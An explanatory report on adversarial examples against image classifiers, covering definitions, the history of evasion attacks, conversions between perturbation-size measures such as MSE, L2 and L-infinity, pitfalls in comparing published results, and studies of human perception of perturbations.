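# Adversarial examples against image classifiers, and the mean squared error needed to flip a classification

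## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier gives it a different, wrong label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs so slightly that the change was hard to see, and the network labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. According to Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in their survey *Adversarial Examples*, such images matter because attackers might exploit them and because they suggest that a network with few errors on ordinary pictures can still be unstable on images close to them.

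### Images and classifiers

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. These numbers, called pixel values, are usually stored in image files as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly divide them by 255, so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and a change of 1 in the file becomes a change of about 0.004.

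An image's pixel values form a list of n numbers, which can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Images with similar pixel values correspond to nearby points. Every calculation of the size of an alteration uses n, and most values of n in this field come from three collections of labelled images.

| Dataset | Content | Image size | Pixel values per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale, 10 classes | 28 × 28 | 784 |
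| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | colour photographs, 1,000 classes in the usual version | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes. The figure of 150,528 applies to those scaled or cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers.

A classifier f with K classes is a function that takes an image x and returns a score for each class, f₁(x), …, f_K(x). Its answer F(x) is the class with the highest score. This notation follows *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022). For MNIST, K is 10. Many networks then convert the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people report as the classifier's confidence. The conversion keeps the order of the scores, so the answer stays the same.

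Most of the classifiers in this report are neural networks, which compute the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds constants, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. A training program sets the weights. It repeatedly runs the network on labelled images, computes a number (the loss) that is large when the scores fit the labels badly, and shifts the weights a little in a direction that lowers the loss. The developers then count the errors on test images that were not used in training.

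### The gradient and the decision boundary

The training program computes how the loss changes with each weight to determine which way to shift the weights. An attacker can use almost the same computation to find how a score changes with each pixel value while the weights stay fixed. The result is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, a list of n numbers that each give the rate at which the score rises as one pixel value rises. If the entry for a pixel value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest for small steps.

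The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Its gradient is w, the list of weights, whatever the image. For a neural network the gradient differs from image to image. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first published in 2013, wrote it out for a small network with one hidden layer of m units and a single output g between 0 and 1:

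$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} = g(1-g)\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

Here $v_{ki}$ is the weight from pixel value i to hidden unit k, $\delta_k$ is that unit's output, and $w_k$ is the weight from the unit to the final output. The sum covers every path by which the pixel value can affect the final output. When g is very close to 0 or 1, the factor g(1 − g) in front of the sum is almost 0. The gradient then gives attackers almost no guidance in practice, even if an adversarial example is nearby.

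With several classes it helps to look at the margin, the score of the true class k minus the best score among the others:

$$m(x) = f_k(x) - \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x)$$

A positive margin means that the answer is correct, and a negative one means that it is wrong. When the margin is zero, two classes tie for the highest score and the image lies on the decision boundary, the set of images at which the answer switches from one class to another. The boundary between two classes is flat for a linear classifier but can bend for a neural network. Flipping a classification means moving the image across the boundary, and the margin falls fastest in the direction opposite to its gradient at the image's current position. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on learned classifiers, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the attacker's problem as making the margin as negative as possible without moving the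 image more than a set distance from the original.

### The definition and what it leaves out

Start from an image x that the classifier gets right. An altered image x′, whose pixel values must still lie between 0 and 1, is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

1. It is close to the original: $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$, where the bars stand for some measure of distance and ε is the perturbation budget.
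2. The answer has changed: $F(x') \neq F(x)$.
3. The true class has not changed.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define an image's true class using a labelling oracle, an idealised human who assigns every image either its class or a "garbage class" if it shows nothing in particular. Their formal conditions for an adversarial example are that the altered image is close to the original and that the classifier's answer changes. They treat the unchanged true class as an underlying assumption. The designers of most experiments also make this assumption, choosing a small ε and taking it for granted that no alteration of that size turns one object into another.

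An ordinary error is not an adversarial example, because nobody altered the image. For example, two of the small networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on MNIST misclassified 1.54% and 1.64% of the unaltered test digits. From such error rates, a developer can learn how often the classifier fails on typical images, but very little about how far a typical image is from the decision boundary.

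Images of noise do not meet the closeness requirement. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presents images that people cannot recognise but that networks label with 99.99% confidence, including white-noise static labelled as a lion. Such an image has no correctly classified original to be close to, and the oracle would put it in the garbage class.

A stop sign with a sticker on it is closer to an adversarial example. The classifier may label it as some other sign, even though any driver can see that its true class is still "stop sign". But the sticker visibly changes the pixel values it covers, by a large part of their range. Whether this breaks the closeness condition depends on how distance is measured. If distance is only the number of altered pixels, a small enough sticker is a small change.

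Closing the open side of a 3 with a pen makes it an 8. A classifier that then answers "8" is correct, so the altered image is not an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues made similar changes to MNIST digits. They turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. To turn an 8 into a 3, they found the closest training image from a different class, shifted and rotated it to line up with the 8, split the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels, and applied only the clusters needed to change the digit.

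Limiting the distance between two images does not ensure that they show the same digit. In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared MNIST digits and found a 4 and a 9 that differ by a mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) of only about 0.010. Random noise with a mean squared error of about 0.029, almost three times as much, left a 4 still plainly a 4. Any limit on mean squared error that allows this noise therefore also allows some changes that turn one digit into another.

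A classifier built to be stable can keep its original label for an image even when a change to the image has made that label wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier with a mathematical guarantee for 87% of MNIST test images. For those images, it will still give the correct original label if no pixel value changes by more than 0.4. This limit allows a mean squared error of up to 0.16. The researchers altered digits by hand within the same limit, and a panel of people gave 88% of the altered digits a new label. The classifier's labels matched the panel's for only 12% of the altered digits, because it kept the original labels as guaranteed.

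A perfect measure of distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task itself. If a measure always put an image closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another, anyone could classify a new image without error by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Modas calls the formal definition of adversarial examples "an ill-posed problem" because what counts as perceptible varies with the observer. Researchers therefore use simple distances and small budgets, which is reasonable as long as the budget stays well below the size of a change that would alter the image's true class.

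Goodfellow prefers a much broader definition, which covers any input that "an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This includes the sticker. It also includes a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a vision model tagged only as "material", because he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. The attack doesn't have to succeed, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adopts the same wording, but notes that recent work had often used the term to mean a small perturbation of a correctly handled example. With this narrower definition, researchers can measure how small the perturbation is. However, it is a poor model of most real attacks, which don't need to be subtle. Goodfellow describes the small-perturbation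 setting as a toy game that is valuable for basic research because it is clear and hard to win.

### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack can end in any wrong class, so it succeeds as soon as the image crosses the boundary into whichever neighbouring class is easiest to reach.

A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output a class the attacker chose beforehand. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building who needs face recognition to mistake him for a particular person with access, since being mistaken for a random stranger would not help him. Biggio and Roli call untargeted attacks "error-generic" and targeted attacks "error-specific", because older security research already used "targeted" for attacks on particular users or samples.

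In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute its gradients exactly. Developers test their classifiers this way when they want to know the worst an attacker could do.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients. Usually he can still submit images and see either the class scores or only the final label. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for different degrees of access, so a claim about a black-box attack means little without a description of what the attacker could observe.

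### Evasion before 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers predate deep image networks. Biggio and Roli trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could evade filters. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Spammers misspelled "bad" words typical of spam and inserted "good" words typical of legitimate mail. To keep the message readable, they needed to change as few words as possible, so it was efficient to start with the words of largest weight, which are the inputs with the largest gradient entries.

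For some years it seemed plausible that nonlinear classifiers would resist adversarial attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of the malicious files through. They attributed this to the classifier's complexity. Biggio and Roli reject that explanation because the attack suited linear classifiers and wasn't designed for a nonlinear one.

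Biggio and colleagues, whose 2013 paper gave the gradient formula above, moved an input step by step down the gradient of the "malicious" score and stopped at a fixed distance from the original. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks were harder to evade because their scores were so flat far from the boundary that the descent could not begin for many files. Evasion became much more frequent after the group added a term to the objective that pulled each file towards known harmless ones.

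They also used the method on MNIST to make a linear classifier misclassify a 3 as a 7. Pixel values changed by 0.025 on average, so the mean squared error was between 0.0006 and 0.025, depending on how far the change was concentrated in a few pixels. The altered digit only weakly resembled a 7 without the second term, but adding the term made it look like a mixture of 3 and 7, partway to a real change of class.

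According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues came across adversarial examples while trying to visualise what networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's classification. They expected to see the background or the shape of the object change, but the changes were almost invisible.

The field inherited two ways of measuring adversarial examples from this early work. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the minimal perturbation, the smallest change that flips the classification of a given image. Biggio and colleagues set a limit on the size of the change and measured how often, and how confidently, the classifier goes wrong within it. Biggio and Roli think it is a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal when the concern is security, because an attacker who can make a larger change will do so to get a confident error. They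 accept the minimal perturbation as the right tool for measuring how sensitive a classifier is.

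## Mean squared error and other measures of perturbation size

Finding a minimal perturbation and staying within a perturbation budget both require a measure of the perturbation's size. Researchers use at least seven such measures. Some are the same quantity in different units, but others have no exact conversion.

Write the perturbation as δ = x′ − x, a list of n numbers, one for each pixel value, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of their squares:

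$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2$$

The MSE squares each change, so a few large changes can outweigh many small ones. Changing one pixel value by 0.1 adds as much to the MSE as changing 100 pixel values by 0.01. The square root of the MSE, called the root-mean-square (RMS) distortion, is easier to picture because it is the typical change per pixel value. Multiplying it by 255 gives the change in grey levels, the whole-number steps in which image files store pixel values. An MSE of 0.0001 is an RMS distortion of 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels.

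### Converting between measures

| Measure | Formula | Conversion to MSE |
|---|---|---|
| RMS distortion | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum \delta_i^2}$ | RMS² |
| L2 distance | $\sqrt{\sum \delta_i^2}$ | L2² / n |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels | $-10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$ | $10^{-\text{PSNR}/10}$ |
| Relative norm r | L2 distance divided by $\sqrt{\sum x_i^2}$ | r² × the average squared pixel value of the original image |
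| L-infinity distance | the largest change to any one pixel value | upper and lower limits only |
| L0 distance | the number of pixel values that change | upper limit only, and only with L-infinity |
| Mean absolute change | the average change, ignoring signs | upper and lower limits only |

For images of the same size, L2 distance and MSE rank perturbations in the same order, so a perturbation that minimises one also minimises the other. The rankings can differ across image sizes, because for a fixed MSE the L2 distance grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. An L2 distance of 0.5 on a 32 by 32 colour image corresponds to the same MSE as an L2 distance of 3.5 on a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 49 times as many pixel values.

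PSNR, a measure from image compression, rises as the change to the image gets smaller. An increase of 10 decibels means the MSE is a tenth as large, and halving the RMS distortion adds about 6 decibels. The formula in the table assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. For values up to 255, the MSE must first be divided by 255².

*DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a method for finding very small perturbations, bases its "average robustness" on the relative norm, which is the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, both treated as lists of numbers. It reports that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image can be enough to fool a classifier. The corresponding MSE depends on the image's brightness. If the image's RMS pixel value is 0.5, the RMS distortion is 0.0005 and the MSE is 0.00000025. For an image half as bright, the MSE is a quarter of that. The relative norm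 also depends on which brightness is assigned the value zero. Shifting all pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the length of the original image but not the differences between images, so the MSE stays the same.

L-infinity distance has no exact conversion because it records only the largest change. The MSE must lie between two limits:

$$\frac{L_\infty^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{MSE} \;\le\; \frac{L_0}{n}\,L_\infty^2 \;\le\; L_\infty^2$$

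For a given L∞ distance, the MSE is lowest when only one pixel value changes and highest, at L∞², when every pixel value changes by the full amount. For CIFAR-10, the highest MSE is 3,072 times the lowest. L0 distance alone is even less informative about the MSE. Changing one pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image gives an L0 distance of 1 whether the value changes by one grey level, for an MSE of 0.000000005, or from black to full brightness, for an MSE of 0.00033.

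A published mean absolute change also limits the MSE, which is at least the square of that change and at most that change times the L-infinity distance. The MSE range given earlier for the altered 3 of Biggio and colleagues comes from these limits, with an L-infinity distance of at most 1.

### Two common budgets on CIFAR-10

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. The largest possible MSE is (8/255)² = 0.00098, which corresponds to a PSNR of 30 decibels and, for a 32×32 colour image, an L2 distance of 1.74. The actual MSE is often lower. For example, random noise spread evenly between −8 and +8 grey levels has an MSE of about 0.00033. The MSE also falls below the limit when an attack tries to brighten pixel values that are already at their maximum, because those values can't increase.

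An L2 budget of 0.5 converts exactly at its limit:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{0.5^2}{3072} = 0.000081, \qquad \text{RMS} = \sqrt{0.000081} = 0.0090 \approx 2.3 \text{ grey levels}$$

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 on an image of 3,072 values has a PSNR of about 41 decibels. Its MSE is one twelfth of the maximum under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but an L2 budget of 0.5 allows some perturbations that the L-infinity budget does not. For example, an attacker can change a single pixel value by 0.5, or about 127 grey levels, which exceeds the L-infinity limit. The same L2 budget also allows a change of 8 grey levels to each of 254 pixel values, which is within the L-infinity limit. A classifier that withstands every perturbation within one budget may therefore fail within the other.

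### Why published figures are hard to compare

Differences in pixel scale cause the largest errors in comparing perturbation sizes. A researcher who leaves pixel values between 0 and 255 gets an L2 distance 255 times as large, and an MSE 65,025 times as large, as one who divides them by 255. Some networks take inputs between −1 and 1, which doubles every difference and quadruples the MSE relative to a scale of 0 to 1. *Foolbox* (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017), a software toolbox for attacking classifiers, avoids the problem by dividing every pixel value by the width of its allowed range before computing any distance. Its "mean squared distance" therefore equals the MSE used in this report.

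A 32 by 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 pixel values, three for each pixel. "Per pixel" can refer to either count, so figures for the same perturbation can differ by a factor of three. L0 distance has the same ambiguity, since recolouring one pixel can count as one change or as three.

The name "L2" also causes confusion. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced an early attack that uses only class scores, defines L2 as the square root of the sum of squares. But its attack program minimises the sum without the root, as many attacks do, and other papers divide the result by something. Printed formulas can also be wrong. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018), which describes a faster successor to ZOO, gives the general norm as $\sum|\delta_i|^{1/p}$ when it should be $(\sum|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$. Taken literally with p = 2, the printed formula would give about 292 for an L2 distance of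 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image.

The table below shows one perturbation, with an L2 distance of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, as different authors might report it.

| Quantity a paper might call "L2" | Pixel values 0 to 1 | Pixel values 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | 127.5 |
| Sum of squares | 0.25 | 16,256 |
| Sum of squares divided by 3,072 pixel values (MSE) | 0.000081 | 5.29 |
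| Sum of squares divided by 1,024 pixels | 0.00024 | 15.9 |
| Square root of the MSE (RMS distortion) | 0.0090 | 2.30 |
| L2 distance divided by 3,072 pixel values | 0.00016 | 0.042 |
| L2 distance divided by 1,024 pixels | 0.00049 | 0.12 |

### An example: the "per-pixel L2" of GenAttack

In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe an attack that uses a genetic algorithm. They tested it on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier whose input is 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. They report a "per-pixel-L2" distance of 0.00023 at an L-infinity distance of 0.05, but give no formula for the per-pixel measure.

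The reported figure can't be the L2 distance divided by the number of pixel values, although that is the obvious reading. If all 268,203 pixel values changed by the full 0.05, the L2 distance would be 0.05 × √268,203 = 25.9. Dividing by 268,203 gives a maximum of 0.000097, and the reported figure is more than twice that. It can't be the undivided L2 distance either, since that is never smaller than the L-infinity distance.

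| Reading of 0.00023 | Largest possible value | Implied MSE | Implied RMS distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance / 268,203 pixel values | 0.000097 | impossible | impossible |
| L2 distance / 89,401 pixels | 0.00029 | 0.0016 | 0.040 |
| Sum of squares / 268,203 (MSE) | 0.0025 | 0.00023 | 0.015 |
| Sum of squares / 89,401 pixels | 0.0075 | 0.000077 | 0.0088 |
| RMS distortion | 0.05 | 0.00000005 | 0.00023 |

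Four candidates fit the arithmetic. RMS distortion is very unlikely, because it would mean an L2 distance of only 0.12. The white-box attack in the *ZOO* experiments, which minimises the distance, needed 0.37 on average to reach any wrong class of Inception-v3. Alzantot and colleagues aimed at chosen classes, which is harder, and their method does not try to shrink the perturbation within the limit.

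The code released as UCLA Networked & Embedded Systems Laboratory's *GenAttack* (2018) computes the L2 distance as the root of the sum of squares and doesn't divide it by anything, so whoever prepared the table must have done the division afterwards. Dividing an average L2 distance by a number of pixels is easy, but getting an average MSE would have meant going back to the individual images and squaring their distances. The code also lets changes accumulate from one generation of candidate images to the next and clips only the finished image to the limit. After roughly 2,200 generations, the median for a success, many pixel values have probably changed by 0.05 or close to it. An RMS distortion of 0.040 fits this better than 0.015 or 0.0088.

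*AutoZOOM* uses the same term as *GenAttack* and shares two authors with it, so it may help define the term. It reports "normalized (per-pixel)" L2 distortion but gives no formula for the normalisation. Its numbers can be checked against *ZOO*, because both papers attacked the same kind of MNIST network. For the ZOO attack on MNIST, *AutoZOOM* reports 0.0035 at the first success. If that were an MSE, the average L2 distance could be at most √(784 × 0.0035) = 1.66. In the *ZOO* experiments, the white-box attack averaged 2.01 and ZOO itself 1.99, both after a long effort to shrink the perturbation. It would be odd if the unrefined first successes were closer to the originals. If 0.0035 is instead the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels, the average distance is 784 × 0.0035 = 2.74, which is plausible for a first success.

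CIFAR-10 results can help show whether the divisor is the number of pixels or the number of pixel values, which are the same for MNIST's greyscale images. *AutoZOOM* reports 0.00054 for ZOO on CIFAR-10. That is an L2 distance of 0.56 if the divisor was 1,024 pixels, or 1.67 if it was 3,072 pixel values. The first is closer to the average of 0.40 reported in *ZOO*. The images and settings differed between the papers, so this isn't proof, but the best reading of "per-pixel L2" in both *AutoZOOM* and *GenAttack* is the L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. On that reading, GenAttack's MSE on ImageNet was about 0.0016, or 10 grey levels RMS. Treating its reported 0.00023 as the MSE would probably understate the MSE by a factor of seven.

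### Summarising results over many images

The distance to the decision boundary varies by image, so researchers have to summarize hundreds or thousands of perturbation sizes in one or two numbers. If an attacker flips five CIFAR-10 images with L2 distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.2, the mean is 0.6, which is larger than four of the five distances. The median is 0.2, and the success rate within a budget of 0.5 is 80%. Neither would change if the hardest image needed a distance of 20 instead of 2.2.

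Rauber and colleagues define a classifier's robustness as the mean size of the minimal perturbation over many images. This mean uses every distance, but a few very stable images can dominate it. It also converts poorly to MSE. Squaring the mean L2 distance of 0.6 and dividing by 3,072 gives an MSE of 0.00012, but the average MSE of the five perturbations is 0.00033. The average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an MSE computed from a published mean L2 distance is a lower limit on the average MSE. Medians convert without this error when the number of images is odd. Success rates are unaffected because an L2 budget and the matching MSE budget allow the same perturbations.

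The success rate at a single budget doesn't show how close the remaining images came to flipping. If every image in a test set needs a perturbation of 9/255 to flip, the success rate is 0% at a budget of 8/255 and 100% at 9/255. Plotting the success rate against the budget avoids this problem, and also gives the median perturbation size, which is the budget at which half the images have flipped.

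Failed attacks are a bigger problem. If the attacker in the example gives up on the hardest image and averages over his successes, the mean falls from 0.6 to 0.2, so a weaker attack makes the classifier look three times easier to fool. Leaving out failures is common. The GenAttack code averages distances over successes only, and Alzantot and colleagues do the same for their median query counts. In the *ZOO* experiments, one black-box attack on CIFAR-10 has an average L2 distance of 5.74, but that average is over only about 48 successes in 900 attempts (5.3%).

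Averaging over only the successful attacks can distort a comparison, as Tu and colleagues' results on ImageNet show. ZOO has a mean "per-pixel L2" of 0.000043 and AutoZOOM one of 0.00013 or more. However, ZOO succeeded on 76% of the images and AutoZOOM on all of them. ZOO may well find smaller perturbations, but its mean leaves out a quarter of the images, quite possibly the hardest ones. Tu and colleagues' "true positive rate" has the same weakness. It is the share of successful attacks that stay within a chosen distortion, so ZOO scores 100% on it despite failing on a quarter of the images.

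One remedy is to count a failure as an infinite distance. The mean is then infinite if any attack fails, but the median is finite as long as more than half of the attacks succeed. Researchers also have to decide how to treat images that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. All three of these papers leave them out. Counting them as successes at distance zero would lower the reported average for the same classifier.

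Even a success rate depends on details that may not be in the table. In targeted tests against Inception-v3, ZOO reached 76% for Tu and colleagues and 18% for Alzantot and colleagues, who used other images and target classes and compared the attacks at an L-infinity distance of 0.05. Perturbation size also depends on the choice of target. For the white-box attack in *ZOO*, the average L2 distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.18 when any wrong class would do and 0.38 when the class was fixed in advance, a more than fourfold difference in MSE. Size also depends on when it is measured. Tu and colleagues and Alzantot and colleagues report it at the first success. The attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) starts with a large perturbation that already works and keeps shrinking it, so its result depends on how long it runs.

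Finally, nearly all published "minimal" perturbations are only the smallest that an attack found. Rauber and colleagues consider the true minimum close to impossible to find in practice, and warn that a failed search can make a classifier look robust. They recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image. The overestimate can be large. On ImageNet, the average perturbation in *DeepFool* was about a tenth the size of the average from an older one-step method on the same networks, or about a hundredth of the MSE.

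### Why researchers settled on L2 and L-infinity

L2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images in n-dimensional space. It suits attackers who minimise the size of the change, δ, because its square has a simple gradient, 2δ. The attack in *ZOO* minimises the squared L2 distance plus a constant times a penalty for not reaching the target class, so a standard optimiser can handle both terms together. Minimising the MSE instead would only divide the first term by n.

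L-infinity distance suits attacks that keep every pixel change within a fixed limit. After each step, the program clips each pixel value's change to the limit separately, as in GenAttack. If the score is roughly linear near the image, the best single step is also easy to compute, because it moves every pixel value by the full limit, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. The MSE of this step is the square of the limit, or less if some pixel values reach 0 or 1 first. L-infinity distance is awkward to minimise directly because its gradient is nonzero only for the pixel value with the largest change.

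L0 distance counts the pixels that changed, which suits attacks that alter a few pixels heavily, such as adding a small sticker. The count rises by one when a pixel changes by any amount, so it has no useful gradient.

Toolboxes have moved from MSE to these norms. The first version of Foolbox offered mean squared distance, mean absolute distance, L-infinity and L0. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, a documentation page for version 2, still lists mean squared distance as the default. In Foolbox's current documentation, many attacks have the norm in their names, usually L2 or L-infinity. Torchattacks, another widely used library, lists L-infinity, L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) for one of its main attacks. The opening example in its *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch* uses a limit of 8/255. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to withstand attacks, has separate CIFAR-10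 tables for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5. Getting an average MSE from these tools requires recording each image's L2 distance, squaring it and dividing by n before averaging.

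## Whether a small mean squared error means an invisible change

Most researchers who report an adversarial example give a distance and leave out any test of what people see. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) describes the Lp norms, the family that includes L0, L2 and L-infinity, as the academic standard and as a stand-in for human perception. Applied to the MSE, the usual reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

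1. Adversarial examples matter because the classifier's answer changes while people see no change.
2. The MSE tracks what people see.
3. So if an altered image has a small MSE and gets a wrong answer, it is an adversarial example.

"See no change" could mean that people don't notice the alteration, or that they notice it but still name the same object. In a grainy photograph of a cat, for example, people notice the grain but still see a cat. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) calls it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. Under either meaning, the MSE could fail as a measure, because a small value could go with an obvious change or a large value with a trivial one.

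### Equal errors, different pictures

| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | MSE | What a viewer would see |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 0.00098 | a white dot |
| Every pixel value moves up or down by 8/255 | 0.00098 | faint grain |
| Every pixel value rises by 0.1 | 0.010 | a slightly brighter picture |
| An edge between black and white halves moves by one pixel | 0.031 | almost the same picture |

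Turning the black pixel white changes three of the image's 3,072 values by 1 each, so the MSE is 3/3,072. The grain's MSE is (8/255)², which is the same to two significant digits. In the last row, moving the edge turns one of the image's 32 columns from white to black, so the MSE is 1/32, which is 32 times that of the white dot.

Changes that look different can have the same MSE because it doesn't depend on where they fall. Shuffling the changes among the pixel values, or reversing some of their signs, leaves the MSE the same as long as every value stays between 0 and 1. The MSE also doesn't depend on what the original image looks like. According to *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks, heavily textured images may hide larger perturbations than smooth ones. Elsayed and colleagues write that a small change can look larger in dark regions.

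*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives examples of images that are far apart in L2 distance but look nearly the same. Other researchers had slightly shifted or rotated CIFAR-10-sized pictures of a dog and a horse, and a network labelled them as a cat and a truck. The L2 distances were at least 15.83, which is an MSE of at least 0.082, or 83 times the maximum under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An attacker who searches only within the usual budgets will miss these images. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that classifiers hardened against L-infinity perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts.

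### How people name images at the same distance

Sharif and colleagues also tested whether changes of similar size can differ in how much they mislead people. They asked 399 participants in the United States to label 25 images each, choosing from ten classes. One group saw unaltered images, and another saw images altered to fool a network. A third group saw images that the researchers had altered by a similar amount, but in a way meant to mislead people as well.

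| Images and distance | MSE | Correct on unaltered images | Correct when aimed at the network | Correct when aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 to 5% of pixels changed on average | at most about 0.05 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 0.012 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance of 0.1 | at most 0.010 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 experiment is the cleanest test of the MSE because every altered image had the same one, 0.012. The researchers kept it fixed by rescaling each perturbation to a length of 6 after every step of the attack. They started one set from images with high structural similarity to the originals (explained below) and the other from images with low similarity. That choice alone lowered people's accuracy from 89% on the first set to 57% on the second, so an MSE of 0.012 is a poor guide to whether they will still recognise the object.

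But an L2 distance of 6 is large, with an MSE 144 times that of the common CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5. Sharif and colleagues chose it because they found no published limit for imperceptible L2 changes, and they accept that fooling people may be impossible at lower thresholds. Their experiment shows that MSE is a poor measure of similarity, but it doesn't settle whether a change with a much smaller MSE would always be invisible.

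### Small changes to the true class

If a change leads people to give an image a different label, it may have changed the true class, as with the altered MNIST digits described earlier. Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to label 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. When their automatic attack succeeded, it changed about 26 of the 784 pixels, for an MSE of at most 0.033. For 55 of the 100 digits it produced, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

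An undefended network agreed with the people's new labels on 80% of the digits whose class had changed, while a network trained to withstand L0 changes agreed on only 38%. For digits altered within an L-infinity limit of 0.3, the undefended network agreed on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that limit agreed on none.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that training for stability within a smaller limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because the classifier may then fail on harmless changes larger than the limit. No single limit avoids both errors when some harmless changes have a larger distance than some changes that alter the class.

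A visible change to a photograph can also have a small MSE. In one example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, which is an MSE of about 0.0024 at 224 by 224 pixels. Random noise of the same L2 distance left the goldfinch visible. Replacing a small object adds little to the MSE because the object covers few pixels. If an object fills 1% of the picture and its replacement differs from it by 0.5 in every pixel value, the MSE is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025.

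Even when every pixel value changes by a similar amount, the pattern of the changes affects what a viewer sees. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, although random changes of that size are meaningless to a viewer. They also cite perturbations of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, with an MSE of up to 0.016, that can gradually change an image from one class to another.

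### Whether people notice

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested whether 330 people could see that photographs of birds, at 224 by 224 pixels, had been altered. Asking people to name the object in an image doesn't test this. Participants first saw examples of clean and perturbed images. They then judged 50 images, made from ten photographs with one clean and four perturbed versions of each.

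| L-infinity budget | Largest possible MSE | How well people spotted the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.000015 | poorly |
| 2/255 | 0.000062 | poorly |
| 4/255 | 0.00025 | most of the time |
| 8/255 | 0.00098 | over 80% of the time |

Participants knew what to look for and saw several versions of each bird, so casual viewers would probably notice less. Even so, a budget of 8/255 is hard to call invisible. The result at 1/255 is more worrying for developers, because an attack within that budget cut an ordinary network's accuracy on the bird photographs from 74% to 0.15%.

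Other recent studies report different thresholds. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) describes a test in which 26 volunteers compared each original face image side by side with its perturbed copy. They could pick either image or answer that the two were the same. They performed at chance with perturbations of 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255.

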